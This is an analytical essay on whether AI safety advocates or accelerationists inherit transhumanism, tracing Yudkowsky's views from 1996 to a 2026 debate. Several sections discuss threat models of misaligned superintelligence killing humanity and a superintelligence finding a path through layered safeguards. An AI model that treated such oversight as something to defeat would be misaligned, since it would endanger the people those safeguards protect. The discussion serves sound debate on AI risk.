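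Yudkowsky came round to this view slowly. He later wrote that in 2001 he had taken up Friendly AI as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. He had reasoned that a superintelligence would discover any objective meaning life had and act on it, but that if there was none, somebody would have to give the machine its goals. The plan let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and then a 20% chance, without facing the whole mistake at once. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the essays about this period, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, dates the change to between roughly 2000 and 2003. Yudkowsky later advised readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

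One of Yudkowsky's readers has illustrated the belief he ended up with by imagining a gnome at the start of any superintelligence's decision procedure, who changes every instruction to maximise value into an instruction to minimise it. The altered machine can reason just as well as the original but does the opposite, so a superintelligence with terrible aims is possible. This doesn't show how likely such a machine is, but it contradicts the assumption Yudkowsky relied on in 1996 and 1998, that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be ethical.

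This chronology weakens Thiel's story. By the time he remembers getting involved, the Institute had already published a book-length treatment of how AI might go wrong, which is reflected in his own recollection that people were working to make AI "friendly". *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, still under the Institute's old name, gives its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. A donor who read it would not have expected a race to build AI. The change Thiel noticed in 2015 may have been in mood, or in his own attention, more than in the Institute's direction.

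The Institute also dropped "Singularity" from its name. On his website, Yudkowsky attributes this to a change in the word's meaning, though it could look like a renunciation of transhumanism. He writes that the word had a much narrower meaning when he and his colleagues founded the Institute and has since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He advises readers to forget the word and think about technology that exceeds the human limit on intelligence.

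### From research to a halt

For about two decades, Yudkowsky responded to the danger by trying to work out how to build a superintelligence safely. MIRI began a new research push in 2017, and in December 2020 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the push had largely failed. "Death with Dignity" appeared on 1 April 2022.

The post's April Fools' Day date caused confusion. TIME (2023) reported that Yudkowsky had put the chance of human survival at 0% and that the announcement was not a joke. According to a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, the title was a joke, and so was the post's last answer to an imagined question, in which Yudkowsky half pretended that the rest of the post was a joke. MIRI had not literally adopted death as a strategy. But the despair about alignment was sincere, and Thiel was entitled to quote it.

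He was on weaker ground about what the post recommended. At Stanford he compared it to handing out Kool-Aid, a reference to the mass deaths in the People's Temple cult in 1978. In the summary that Ladish gives in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Yudkowsky argues that humanity is very likely doomed, and that the right response is to maximise the "log odds" of its survival. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen. Taking the logarithm means that every doubling of the odds counts the same, however low they were to begin with:

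- Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log odds (using natural logarithms).
- Raising it from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69, although the gain in probability is only a tenth as large.

Someone who thinks this way has nearly as much reason to work when the chance of success is one in a thousand as when it is one in a hundred. Yudkowsky called these gains "dignity". Ladish found the name demotivating and depressing, and thought it would make people worse at improving the odds. Thiel's reaction suggests that Ladish was at least partly right.

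Yudkowsky did change his methods. In an earlier interview with John Horgan, published in Scientific American as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he doubted that any law could delay AI for long. In February 2023 he told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, how bad he thought the situation was. He told TIME that he had expected to be "a tiny voice shouting into the void", and that he spoke out more because people listened.

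The following month Yudkowsky (2023) did ask for a law, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough–We Need to Shut It All Down*. He had declined to sign the open letter for a six-month pause because he thought it asked for too little. He noted that getting from the first work on AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and said that making superintelligence safe, only in the sense that it would not kill literally everyone, could very reasonably take at least half as long. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to enforce it. He said he might allow AI systems built only for biology and biotechnology and kept well short of planning or conversation, but would drop this exception at once if it complicated matters.

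MIRI followed him, telling its supporters that its top priority was now public communication and policy (MIRI, 2024). It had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier AI. It wanted the stop to last "a very long time", until the world found some realistic path forward. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to a general audience. The title is unconditional, but the book's prediction covers only superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding.

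### Whether his aims changed

Between 1996 and 2025 Yudkowsky went from urging faster AI development to asking governments to halt it. Thiel would be right about him if transhumanism were a policy on the speed of AI research, but the wording of Yudkowsky's demands suggests that he still shares transhumanism's goals and disagrees about whether the current way of pursuing them is safe. MIRI wants a halt that ends when someone finds a way forward. The book's prediction depends on present methods. The exception for biotechnology, which he would readily give up, covers the field that most transhumanists hope will cure ageing. He has also continued to defend transhumanism by name, as a simpler form of humanism.

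One of his aims did change. In 1998 he already thought the Powers might kill everyone and was willing to let them, so the change went beyond his beliefs about means. His willingness depended partly on a factual belief that whatever replaced humanity would be ethical and might give meaning to all the people who had died. When he stopped believing that superintelligence guaranteed this, he lost his reason for regarding extinction as a worthwhile sacrifice. He came to care again whether he and everyone else survived, which is closer to More's principles than his 1998 position was. That earlier position is more like the post-humanism of the e/acc founders.

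The harder objection to Yudkowsky is that the halt may last too long. Thirty years is longer than many of today's transhumanists can expect to live, and nobody has said exactly what evidence would end the halt. Someone who still sincerely wants a posthuman future may defeat that aim by supporting a policy under which it never arrives. Whether this applies to Yudkowsky depends on whether alignment is as hard as he thinks, which neither side can settle by appealing to loyalty to the old movement.

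### Allies who reject the posthuman future

A policy as large as Yudkowsky's also needs allies, and some of the available ones despise transhumanism. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Bannon's programme *War Room* has an editor for transhumanism, Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon: Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity* (2023).

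This is better evidence for Thiel's charge than "Death with Dignity". Allen treats superintelligence as one part of a larger attempt to remake human beings, and he would see a successful ban on it as a first victory. A transhumanist who campaigns with him helps people who will later oppose brain implants and genetic enhancement too.

Safety advocates can reply that signatories committed themselves only to the statement they signed. It covers superintelligence, not longevity research, uploading or embryo selection. It also sets conditions for lifting the ban, which a committed opponent of the posthuman future would have no reason to want. Campaigns for a single law often bring together people who agree about little else. This one almost has to, since a treaty needs the support of very large numbers of people, few of whom have ever been transhumanists. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2023 article that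 his policy could pass only if politicians realised that their own children would die otherwise, an appeal that has nothing to do with uploading.

The reply is convincing about motives but less so about consequences. The second condition requires public support before anyone may build superintelligence, so Bannon's audience would have a say in when the ban ends. If they object to posthumans as such, no proof of safety will change their minds, and a transhumanist who signs has to count on the rest of the public to outvote them.

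Accelerationists have made a similar bet. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies their own insult, "decel," to Trump, whom many of them supported, and traces the industry's hopes back to Andreessen's manifesto and e/acc. The standard that makes Yudkowsky answerable for Bannon would also make accelerationists answerable for Trump.

### Decels at the head of AI companies

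By the autumn of 2026, people who run leading AI companies were also asking for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators in the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

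Amodei now fits the dictionary's definition of a decel, though he is also trying to build the most capable AI systems. His proposal is much milder than Yudkowsky's, since companies would continue development under pacing, whereas Yudkowsky wants them to stop. Calling both men decels obscures the difference that matters most to the charge of Luddism, which is that Amodei leads one of the companies building the technology, while the weavers who broke looms did not own the mills.

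By then, the e/acc movement was poorly placed to enforce the label. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a LessWrong post, treats the summer of 2024, when Beff Jezos was relentlessly posting optimism, as a period that has ended. The most prominent resistance to pacing came from outside the movement. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, though he also mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Trump, the supposed decel president, rejected guardrails altogether. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

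## The safety advocates' claim to protect the posthuman future

Safety advocates who came out of transhumanism deny that they have deserted it. They want very long lives, better minds and a universe full of people, and they believe that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy any chance of these. They therefore argue that caution serves the transhumanist project and that accelerationists endanger it. E/acc supporters make the same accusation against safety advocates. According to a participant in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, they earnestly believe that safety advocates stand in the way of longevity, prosperity and the colonisation of the galaxy.

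### Transhumanism as simplified humanism

Yudkowsky gave the ethical basis for the claim in a short 2007 essay, *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, some years after he had given up his early enthusiasm for acceleration. He begins with two easy cases. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be good to save a six-year-old girl lying unconscious on a railway line, and to cure a 45-year-old man of an illness that would not kill him but would make his life much worse.

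He then looks for the rule behind these judgements. The obvious one is that life and health are good, and death and sickness are bad. That rule also covers a 95-year-old dying of old age and a 120-year-old who is starting to feel unwell, if medicine ever becomes able to help them. Anyone who would save the girl but not the 95-year-old has to add an exception to the rule and say at what age it begins and why. Yudkowsky adds that the age of the technology shouldn't matter either. Penicillin and gene therapy can both save lives, even if people who grew up with penicillin find it ordinary and may find gene therapy frightening.

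He makes the same argument about intelligence. In his example, a nine-year-old boy has an IQ of 120, which lead exposure will gradually lower to 110 unless somebody acts. His sister has an IQ of 110, which a treatment without side effects could raise to 120. If it is worth protecting the boy's IQ, it is also worth raising his sister's. Someone who would help only the boy seems to believe that each child's present score is the right one.

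Transhumanism, on this account, is ordinary humanism without the exceptions. Yudkowsky calls it simpler because it "requires fewer bits to specify", meaning that it can be described more briefly. It has no upper limit, since a limit would be another exception. He treats whether physics permits a lifespan of a million years as a separate question of fact. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom similarly traces the movement's roots to the rational humanism of the Enlightenment.

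The argument works well against the belief that old age makes a death acceptable in itself, but less well against objections that concern other people. Verdon's worry about an immortal king is about what one endless life would do to everyone else, whereas Yudkowsky considers each life separately. A simple rule can also be wrong outside the cases that suggested it. For example, more food is good for people who are hungry, but not for people who have already eaten enough.

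However, readers who share the essay's ethics need only accept that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone to reach the safety advocates' position. The girl on the railway line and the 95-year-old would both die, and the longer and richer their lives might have been, the greater the loss. Accelerationists who share the ethics therefore have to dispute that premise. They can also point out that Yudkowsky's rule applies to the deaths that faster medical progress would prevent, so the rule alone doesn't favour delay.

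### The future that Yudkowsky and Soares want

Yudkowsky has not lowered his hopes since 2007. *More Everything Forever* (2025), by the science writer Adam Becker, opens with them, and Farrell's review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), quotes several. They include perfect health, immortality and a "glorious transhumanist future" if people get AI right. Yudkowsky says that anyone who imagines something worse than mansions with robotic servants for everyone is not being ambitious enough.

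His institute, MIRI, has the same aim. It wrote in a 2024 report that failing to build smarter-than-human systems someday "would be tragic", and that it wanted humanity to build them once people knew how to do so safely. The statement appears in a footnote. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes it as evidence that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) hides Yudkowsky and Soares's desire to see superintelligence built, and says the book leads readers to think that nobody should ever build it.

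The complaint is fair about the printed book but not about its website, where the two men answer readers' questions. In reply to *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, and that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including those that run on transistors. They would find it dystopian to lock civilisation into twenty-first-century values forever. They say they are addressing "fellow technophiles", people who have learned to distrust ideologies opposed to progress.

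*Losing the Future*, another part of the online supplement, describes in the most detail what they fear losing. They write that they don't much care whether the inhabitants of the far future have two eyes or five, but they would like the galaxies to be "full of entities who care about one another, having fun". They would call it a tragedy if a superintelligence filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, even if every copy felt as much pleasure as possible.

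They think a misaligned superintelligence would probably not produce even that much. They argue that a feature of human life will survive into the distant future only if something powerful wants it to. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played well without feeling pleasure or pain, and they see no reason why those feelings would have made it more efficient. A superintelligence might likewise pursue its goals without consciousness and have no motive to create conscious beings. They guess that the chance it would care about consciousness is significantly less than 50%, and that the chance it would care about happy experiences is lower still.

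Safety advocates fear a future, ten thousand years from now, in which machines have enclosed every star in a region ten thousand light years in radius to harvest its energy, and nobody is happy. Verdon prefers to measure progress by energy use, and by that measure this civilisation would be an enormous success. He would reply that conscious minds will win the competition, so unconscious machines won't control the stars. But if he is wrong, measuring energy use would not reveal it.

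Yudkowsky's hope for posthumans differs somewhat from a promise to save present humans. Truthdig quotes a conversation in which he said that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun, "I would ultimately make that trade-off." He insisted that people do not face that choice. The remark still shows that he keeps part of his 1998 position, when he was ready to let humanity die for something greater, though he now requires good evidence that the replacement would be good. The remark is hard to reconcile with the 2007 essay, since a rule that people should save anyone in danger doesn't obviously allow them to sacrifice everyone for better successors.

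### Bostrom's "Existential Risks"

Safety advocates can also claim that their subject began inside transhumanism. Bostrom set it out in "Existential Risks", a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the World Transhumanist Association had started as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. He sorted existential catastrophes into four kinds:

- In a "bang", a sudden disaster makes humanity extinct.
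- In a "crunch", people survive but can never become posthuman.
- In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arises, but it covers only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable.
- In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses almost everything that people value.

One of the bangs is a badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom imagines one that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

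Anyone could worry about a bang, but the other three categories assume that humanity should hope to become posthuman in the right way. A bioconservative, who opposes altering human nature by technology, would have no reason to call a crunch a disaster. Bostrom's paper is therefore good evidence that concern about existential risk began as a transhumanist's concern for the success of the transhumanist project.

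Other transhumanists also regarded the study of danger as part of their work. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, published by Humanity+ (formerly the World Transhumanist Association), repeats a definition of transhumanism that includes studying the "potential dangers" of technologies that would overcome human limits. Under this definition, someone can warn about AI and still be a transhumanist, but the definition doesn't specify how much danger would justify a ban.

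### Halting AI and enhancing people

Yudkowsky and Soares differ from bioconservatives most clearly in what they want to happen after a halt. In their answer to *Are you anti-technology?*, they support nuclear energy, cryonics, the enhancement of human intelligence, and trials that infect volunteers with a disease to test a treatment. They even defend London's burning of coal during industrialisation, though it gave many people lung cancer, because they think industrialisation left the world better off.

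They also reject the precautionary principle, the rule that authorities should restrict a technology that may cause serious harm, even without proof. They treat superintelligence differently because of how many people it puts at risk. They think a customer who understands the dangers of an invention may risk his own life, but an AI company is risking everyone's, at odds they consider awful.

Some safety advocates want governments to stop the AI race first. Biotechnologists would then raise the intelligence of some researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. A large number of these researchers would spend years or decades on the alignment problem before anyone built a superintelligence.

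In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Soares hope that sufficiently enhanced people would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it really would. Alchemists believed they were learning to turn lead into gold, and could not tell this feeling from real knowledge. Researchers in most sciences can recover from such mistakes by running experiments and trying again, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with superintelligence to be fatal. They cite Einstein as a precedent for the kind of thinking they hope for, because he worked out general relativity mostly by thinking, long before satellite clocks confirmed it.

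Many AI researchers would prefer to have AI systems solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI system able to solve it would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They trust enhanced humans more because such people would have nearly the same brains and emotions as everyone else. They still worry that a group of enhanced researchers might seize power, and suggest choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly, and putting them in a well-designed institution.

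The plan gives a more practical role to Yudkowsky's old interest in raising human intelligence, on which he wrote a guide in 1996. It is also more ambitious than the project he once described to Scientific American, in which ordinary researchers, paid as well as those at the top hedge funds, would work in secret on an island so that their results would not help anyone else build a dangerous machine.

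The methods are much less clear than the purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares report that several biotech researchers see promising near-term approaches, and their phrase "genetically engineered supergeniuses" suggests changing genes. Parents using IVF could choose embryos with genetic variants linked to higher intelligence, but the range of differences between siblings would limit the gain. Producing people much smarter than Einstein would probably require editing many genes at once, which is much harder. Either method would also be slow, because a child conceived in 2027 would not turn 25 until 2053 and would then need years or decades to do the research.

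Brain-computer implants and other neural methods could in principle help adults who are already trained. But an implant good enough to make someone a better thinker than Einstein might depend on computing technology that AI developers could also use. Such an implant would also make the enhanced person harder to trust. *The prospect of accelerated AI safety progress*, a LessWrong post, raises the possibility that something part human and part AI could end up ruling people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that enhanced people would be safe because their minds would remain close to ordinary ones, but this argument becomes less convincing as more of their thinking happens in silicon.

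Yudkowsky's own early rule, Algernon's Law, gives another reason for doubt, because it implies that any simple improvement to the mind has a drawback. The drawback may no longer matter, such as a larger brain needing more food than hunter-gatherers could find. But it might also be a higher risk of mental illness, a serious problem in someone responsible for everyone's survival.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it is "very uncertain" whether the plan to have scientists make people smarter than Einstein would work, and they recommend trying other non-AI routes alongside it. The plan still answers the charge of Luddism better than any statement of hopes could, because a Luddite or a bioconservative would not want it.

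### Whether accelerationists care who survives

Some safety advocates accuse accelerationists in turn of not caring whether anyone lives to enjoy the future. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made this charge in "Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists", written in December 2023 after *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Verdon. Mowshowitz argued that Verdon was promoting actions that Verdon himself thought likely to kill all humans, and that Verdon would be content with that result.

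Mowshowitz was careful not to say this of every accelerationist. He mentioned surveys in which perhaps 15% of the people willing to put "e/acc" in their profiles agreed with such a position. He believed most of the rest wanted humanity to survive and had not thought the matter through.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quoted in the post, saw little to debate. As he understood it, he and Verdon agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes and disagreed only about whether the outcome was good.

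Several readers thought this was unfair to Verdon. One complained that Mowshowitz showed little curiosity about Verdon's views and spent much of the post on what Yudkowsky thought they were. The reader quoted the founders' own notes, in which they predict that conscious minds will outcompete unconscious ones, and concluded that the accusation of not caring about consciousness was false. Another commenter passed on a friend's defence of e/acc as a movement that trusts markets to keep AI aligned. In the friend's view, accelerationists don't expect AI to kill everyone, because losing all its customers would be a terrible economic loss.

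The readers were right to reject the broad charge that Verdon wants an empty universe. He told Lex Fridman that consciousness is precious and that he expects people to augment themselves and live alongside AI. But the founders' notes do support a narrower charge. They give no special protection to the people alive now, and their argument would still favour acceleration if AI systems replaced those people, provided that the new minds were conscious and kept growing.

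The two sides also disagree about facts, although Yudkowsky said there was nothing factual to discuss. Verdon predicts that competition will favour conscious minds, while Yudkowsky and Soares think an efficient mind probably won't need consciousness. One reader called this a central crux, and others pointed out that neither side had offered much evidence. If Verdon shared Yudkowsky's prediction, his own values would give him a reason to slow down.

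Mowshowitz reported that Verdon had turned down a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and withdrawn from another. Verdon did debate Connor Leahy, the head of an AI safety company, as Mowshowitz acknowledged in his sequel, *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*. A commenter there quoted a phrase about the entities "most inclined towards growth" and observed that such an entity is usually called a cancer, which tends to kill its host. This criticism of e/acc is more accurate than the claim that its founders want everyone dead, because it concerns what they chose to measure.

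### A halt with no end date

Bostrom's categories also pose a problem for the safety advocates. The crunches he listed include a misguided world government, or another fixed social order, that permanently stops technological progress. A permanent ban on superintelligence could fit this description. If so, it would be an existential catastrophe by the same definition that safety advocates apply to misaligned AI, and MIRI's footnote suggests that the institute would agree.

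Their claim to protect the posthuman future therefore requires that the halt eventually end. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend backing off "for the foreseeable future", until researchers understand AI much better, and give no date. According to *The prospect of accelerated AI safety progress*, people who want a multi-decade pause expect that understanding to require intellectual leaps as great as any in the history of thought. Nobody can say when such leaps will come. The post itself assumes that no such pause will happen.

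The best reply is that a later generation can lift an unnecessary halt but cannot undo an extinction. This is a good reason to prefer too much caution to too little, as long as people can still lift the halt. But a treaty strong enough to stop every country from building superintelligence would need inspectors, courts and a threat of force, and the people who ran them might be reluctant to give them up. The reply also offers nothing to those who would die during the halt. They include many in Yudkowsky's own circle, if *Varieties of Doom* is right that the quest to defeat death drives LessWrong, the forum he founded, more than any wish for flying cars or superhuman powers.

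Other safety advocates have proposed a shorter delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan for an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would work towards superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The extra time would let governments deal with the loss of control over AI, the concentration of power and mass unemployment.

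A decade-long slowdown is much easier to reconcile with transhumanist hopes than an indefinite halt. But a child genetically enhanced at the start would be about nine at the end, so the plan could not rely on enhanced researchers, whereas an indefinite halt would allow time for them to grow up. The slowdown also lets companies keep scaling, which Yudkowsky and Soares think would kill everyone at any speed unless somebody had solved alignment first.

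### Safety advocates who do not want a posthuman future

Many people who want AI slowed have no wish to become posthuman. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* that people should prevent the development of uncontrollable general AI and superintelligence while building many other forms of AI. He wants AI to remain a human tool, though he writes of choosing not to let machines supplant humanity "at least for a while", which doesn't rule out a different choice later. But his case for safety doesn't depend on anyone ever uploading a mind or living past 120.

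Truthdig's reviewer goes further and calls for a permanent ban. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably annihilate everyone. He doesn't believe anyone could control a system that continually rewrote itself, and he thinks posthumans would replace the human species even if someone could. He therefore sees the future Yudkowsky hopes to protect as a second reason for the ban.

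Only one part of the safety movement, therefore, claims to protect the posthuman future, and the arguments of Aguirre and Truthdig's reviewer don't depend on that claim. This does not make Yudkowsky's version insincere. Mowshowitz wrote that most of the people accelerationists call decels are among the most pro-technology people anywhere, and warned that accelerationists would face much less friendly opponents once the argument reached the general public. Two years later Steve Bannon signed the Future of Life Institute's statement.

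Yudkowsky and Soares knowingly accept allies who oppose human enhancement. In their answer about making humans smarter, they tell these readers that everyone can still cooperate on shutting down frontier AI, and they propose to wait until the immediate danger has passed before arguing about whether enhancement should be "illegal or subsidized". That makes sense if the alternative is death within a few years. But they consider enhancement the most promising way out of the halt. If their allies won the later argument and made it illegal, Yudkowsky and Soares would have helped to create a halt that they no longer had a good way to end.

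## What the original transhumanists and outside critics say

Several leading members of the Extropians list still write and speak about AI, and they disagree about which camp has stayed true to the old movement. Some critics of the whole tradition think the quarrel over the inheritance is minor, because in their view both camps plainly belong to that tradition.

### The debate of 9 January 2026

Natasha Vita-More brought four members of the old transhumanist circle together online: herself, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In her invitation, *AI and Human Change* (2025), she called them "longtime friends with different views". She complained that the debate about AI had shrunk to two extremes, total prohibition and unquestioned acceleration. Yudkowsky could speak for prohibition, but none of the four belonged to e/acc, so no one represented unquestioned acceleration.

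Vita-More hosted the event, and she criticizes Yudkowsky's argument on the website of the Human+ AI Project, which held it. She argues that his metaphors only weakly support his conclusion and that he treats a possibility as a certainty. The paperclip story, she says, assumes an AI with rigid goals and leaves out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems.

Giulio Prisco reported on the event for Mindplex. The fullest written account is Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the 70-minute recording. The two accounts agree on the main positions but differ on some details. The summary mentions Yudkowsky's claim to the paperclip example but not Sandberg's, for instance, so its details need some caution.

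More asked Yudkowsky whether his forecast applied only to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky said that any "black box" method, whose inner workings people can't inspect, would lead to much the same disaster. He would begin to reconsider only for a very different, transparent technology, and watching how people had handled AI had made him more pessimistic even about that. He compared interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, to playing a game against a smarter alien whose mind the player has learned to read, while the alien keeps getting smarter.

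More did not say the risk was zero, but he wanted the calculation to include the harm of not building AI, above all the deaths from ageing that AI might prevent. He also thought only an authoritarian world regime could stop everyone from building it, and that such a regime would itself threaten humanity's future. He found the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book compelling as stories, but thought their ending was fixed in advance. He didn't see why many AI systems, with different training and under different pressures, should all turn against people, when some might make trade-offs or stop at a result that was good enough.

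Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, would look to its victims just like an AI with one. He pointed out that Bill Gates wants many different things but isn't going to give you a billion dollars. This is a good answer to the idea that complicated goals make a mind kind, but a weaker answer to More's question about many AI systems. Gates doesn't rob strangers, partly because courts and other powerful people would stop him, and More could hope that AI systems would restrain one another in a similar way. It is unclear whether that restraint would also protect people.

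More also doubted that language models would become superintelligent. He told the meeting that developers were running out of good training data and that the models had done nothing truly novel. In *A conversation with Max More*, he told Prisco that he did not expect these models to solve ageing in the immediate future. This weakens his warning about the harm of not building AI, because if the present systems won't cure ageing, halting them would cause fewer deaths than the warning suggests. But if they can't become superintelligent, there is also less reason to halt them. The technology is also changing quickly, so new models could soon prove More wrong.

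### Sandberg's middle position

Sandberg agreed with Yudkowsky that the danger was real and with More that something short of a ban might contain it. He thought AI systems with messy, changeable goals were closer to human brains than to paperclip maximisers. Nobody could prove such systems safe, but several imperfect safeguards might be enough. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard has holes, like a slice of cheese, but an accident has to get through every slice. Four independent safeguards that each stop 90% of accidents would together let through one in ten thousand.

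The arithmetic assumes that the layers are independent. A superintelligence, unlike an accident, might search for holes in them, and it would need to find only one path through. Yudkowsky answered that his book's title did not say AI "might maybe possibly kill you". Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail and said the practical question was whether people could add enough of them.

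He then placed AI somewhere between nuclear weapons and computer viruses. Nuclear weapons need control from the top because no market will keep them out of the wrong hands, while viruses don't because antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep the attackers roughly in check. He partly agreed with Yudkowsky on treaties, since long, dull agreements do change how governments behave. But inspectors would have a harder job with AI, because enriching uranium takes a huge plant, while AI is becoming more efficient and easier to run on small machines.

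According to an unsigned summary from Stellar Moments, Sandberg also said that he had nearly synthesised a bioweapon using a language model. That is weak evidence for such a startling claim, and he may not have meant it literally. His broader point was that malicious people using AI are a more concrete near-term danger than superintelligence.

Vita-More suggested that people should give some weight to what AI systems prefer, even before anyone knows whether they are conscious. She called this "bilateral alignment". Every relationship needs some slack, she said, and a trader who takes every last dime soon has nobody to trade with. This advice suits parties who need each other, but it applies less clearly to a superintelligence that needs nothing from people, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

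Yudkowsky and Sandberg came closest to agreeing on uploading. Sandberg has long favoured it as a slow but possible route to superintelligence, because an uploaded person would at least begin with human values. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads who would alter one of their number, watch what happened, and carefully progress towards minds able to solve alignment. His plan was one of the most transhumanist of the evening, although he was the participant who most wanted to stop AI.

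Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". In 2023, he had said almost the reverse about Verdon, the founder of e/acc. He thought they agreed about what would happen but disagreed about whether it was good. If he is right both times, Yudkowsky still shares a project with More and Sandberg that Verdon does not share.

Prisco divided them differently, writing in Mindplex of a growing tension between "doomers" and transhumanists and placing himself in "the transhumanist camp". This wording makes optimism about AI a condition of being a transhumanist. Yet in the same article he counts all four speakers, including Yudkowsky, among the icons of the mailing list where today's transhumanism was born.

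Prisco gives reasons for his optimism. He writes that other people are black boxes too and sometimes behave horribly, but he accepts this as part of living in a complex world. He thinks some misalignment is healthy, and would like people to treat AI systems as persons and as humanity's "mind children". Someone could reject all of this and still want to live for a thousand years as an upload. Prisco's reasons bear on whether people should build superintelligence, but they don't settle whether someone who opposes building it has stopped being a transhumanist.

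### Two other arguments among friends

In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) tried to find a position between the extremes. Replying in June 2023 to an essay by More on the "existential opportunity" of AI, he objected that More offered only two choices, to stop out of fear or to hurry towards the benefits. Wood imagined travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river. They can turn back, plunge in and mock anyone who mentions piranhas, or look for a good place to build a bridge.

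Wood's second objection concerned how to combine probabilities. More had discussed a list of eight conditions, taken from the writer Rohit Krishnan, that must all hold before AI destroys humanity, such as the AI being really intelligent, uncontrollable, deceptive and able to act in the world. If each condition has a 50% chance and they are independent, multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.4%. Wood replied that this describes only one route to disaster. He argued that hackers, design flaws, unfamiliar environments and unforeseen interactions between AI systems could each open another, and that the probabilities of different routes should be added.

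The probabilities of the conditions along one route are multiplied, while the chances of separate routes roughly add. Five independent routes with a 2% chance each give a total risk of nearly 10%. But the conditions along a route are connected. An AI that is good at deceiving people is presumably also harder to control, so multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent makes the result too small.

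More replied three days later and partly conceded. He said he had been uneasy about multiplying and had instead presented his list as obstacles to disaster. He still thought this mostly right for the specific scenario of AI doom, but agreed that adding made sense for the whole range of AI risks. He rejected the charge of binary thinking. His essay had proposed measures that would slow AI compared with doing nothing, including legal liability for its creators and users, product recalls and insurance.

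Wood and More still disagreed about regulation. Wood wanted regulators to distinguish "harm", which is local and lets people learn from their mistakes, from "ruin", which is global and leaves no chance to learn. More accepted that caution has a place but distrusted any central department for AI. He argued that an agency may behave badly however sensible its founding rules are, citing American nuclear regulation and the economist Gordon Tullock's work on the incentives of officials.

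Wood's distinction exposes a weakness in More's alternative. Liability deters a company because somebody can sue it after an accident. If the accident kills everyone, nobody can sue and no insurer can pay, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage a company from taking that risk. But More's doubts about agencies would still apply to Wood's regulators.

Wood also insisted that people worried about AI were "emphatically" not saying that everyone was doomed unless all development of advanced AI stopped. Yudkowsky had published a very similar claim three months earlier. Wood's position is closer to Sandberg's and doesn't fit either camp's slogans well.

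The computer scientist Mark Miller also disagrees with Yudkowsky, though the two have similar long-term goals, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *ASI Risks* (2025). They talked for four hours at the Foresight Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, with Christine Peterson moderating. Foresight Institute's *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller* is subtitled "Similar premises, opposite conclusions". Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that bans everyone from building superintelligence. Miller thinks such a pause would increase the chance of a "singleton", a superintelligence with no rivals, which he regards as the greatest danger.

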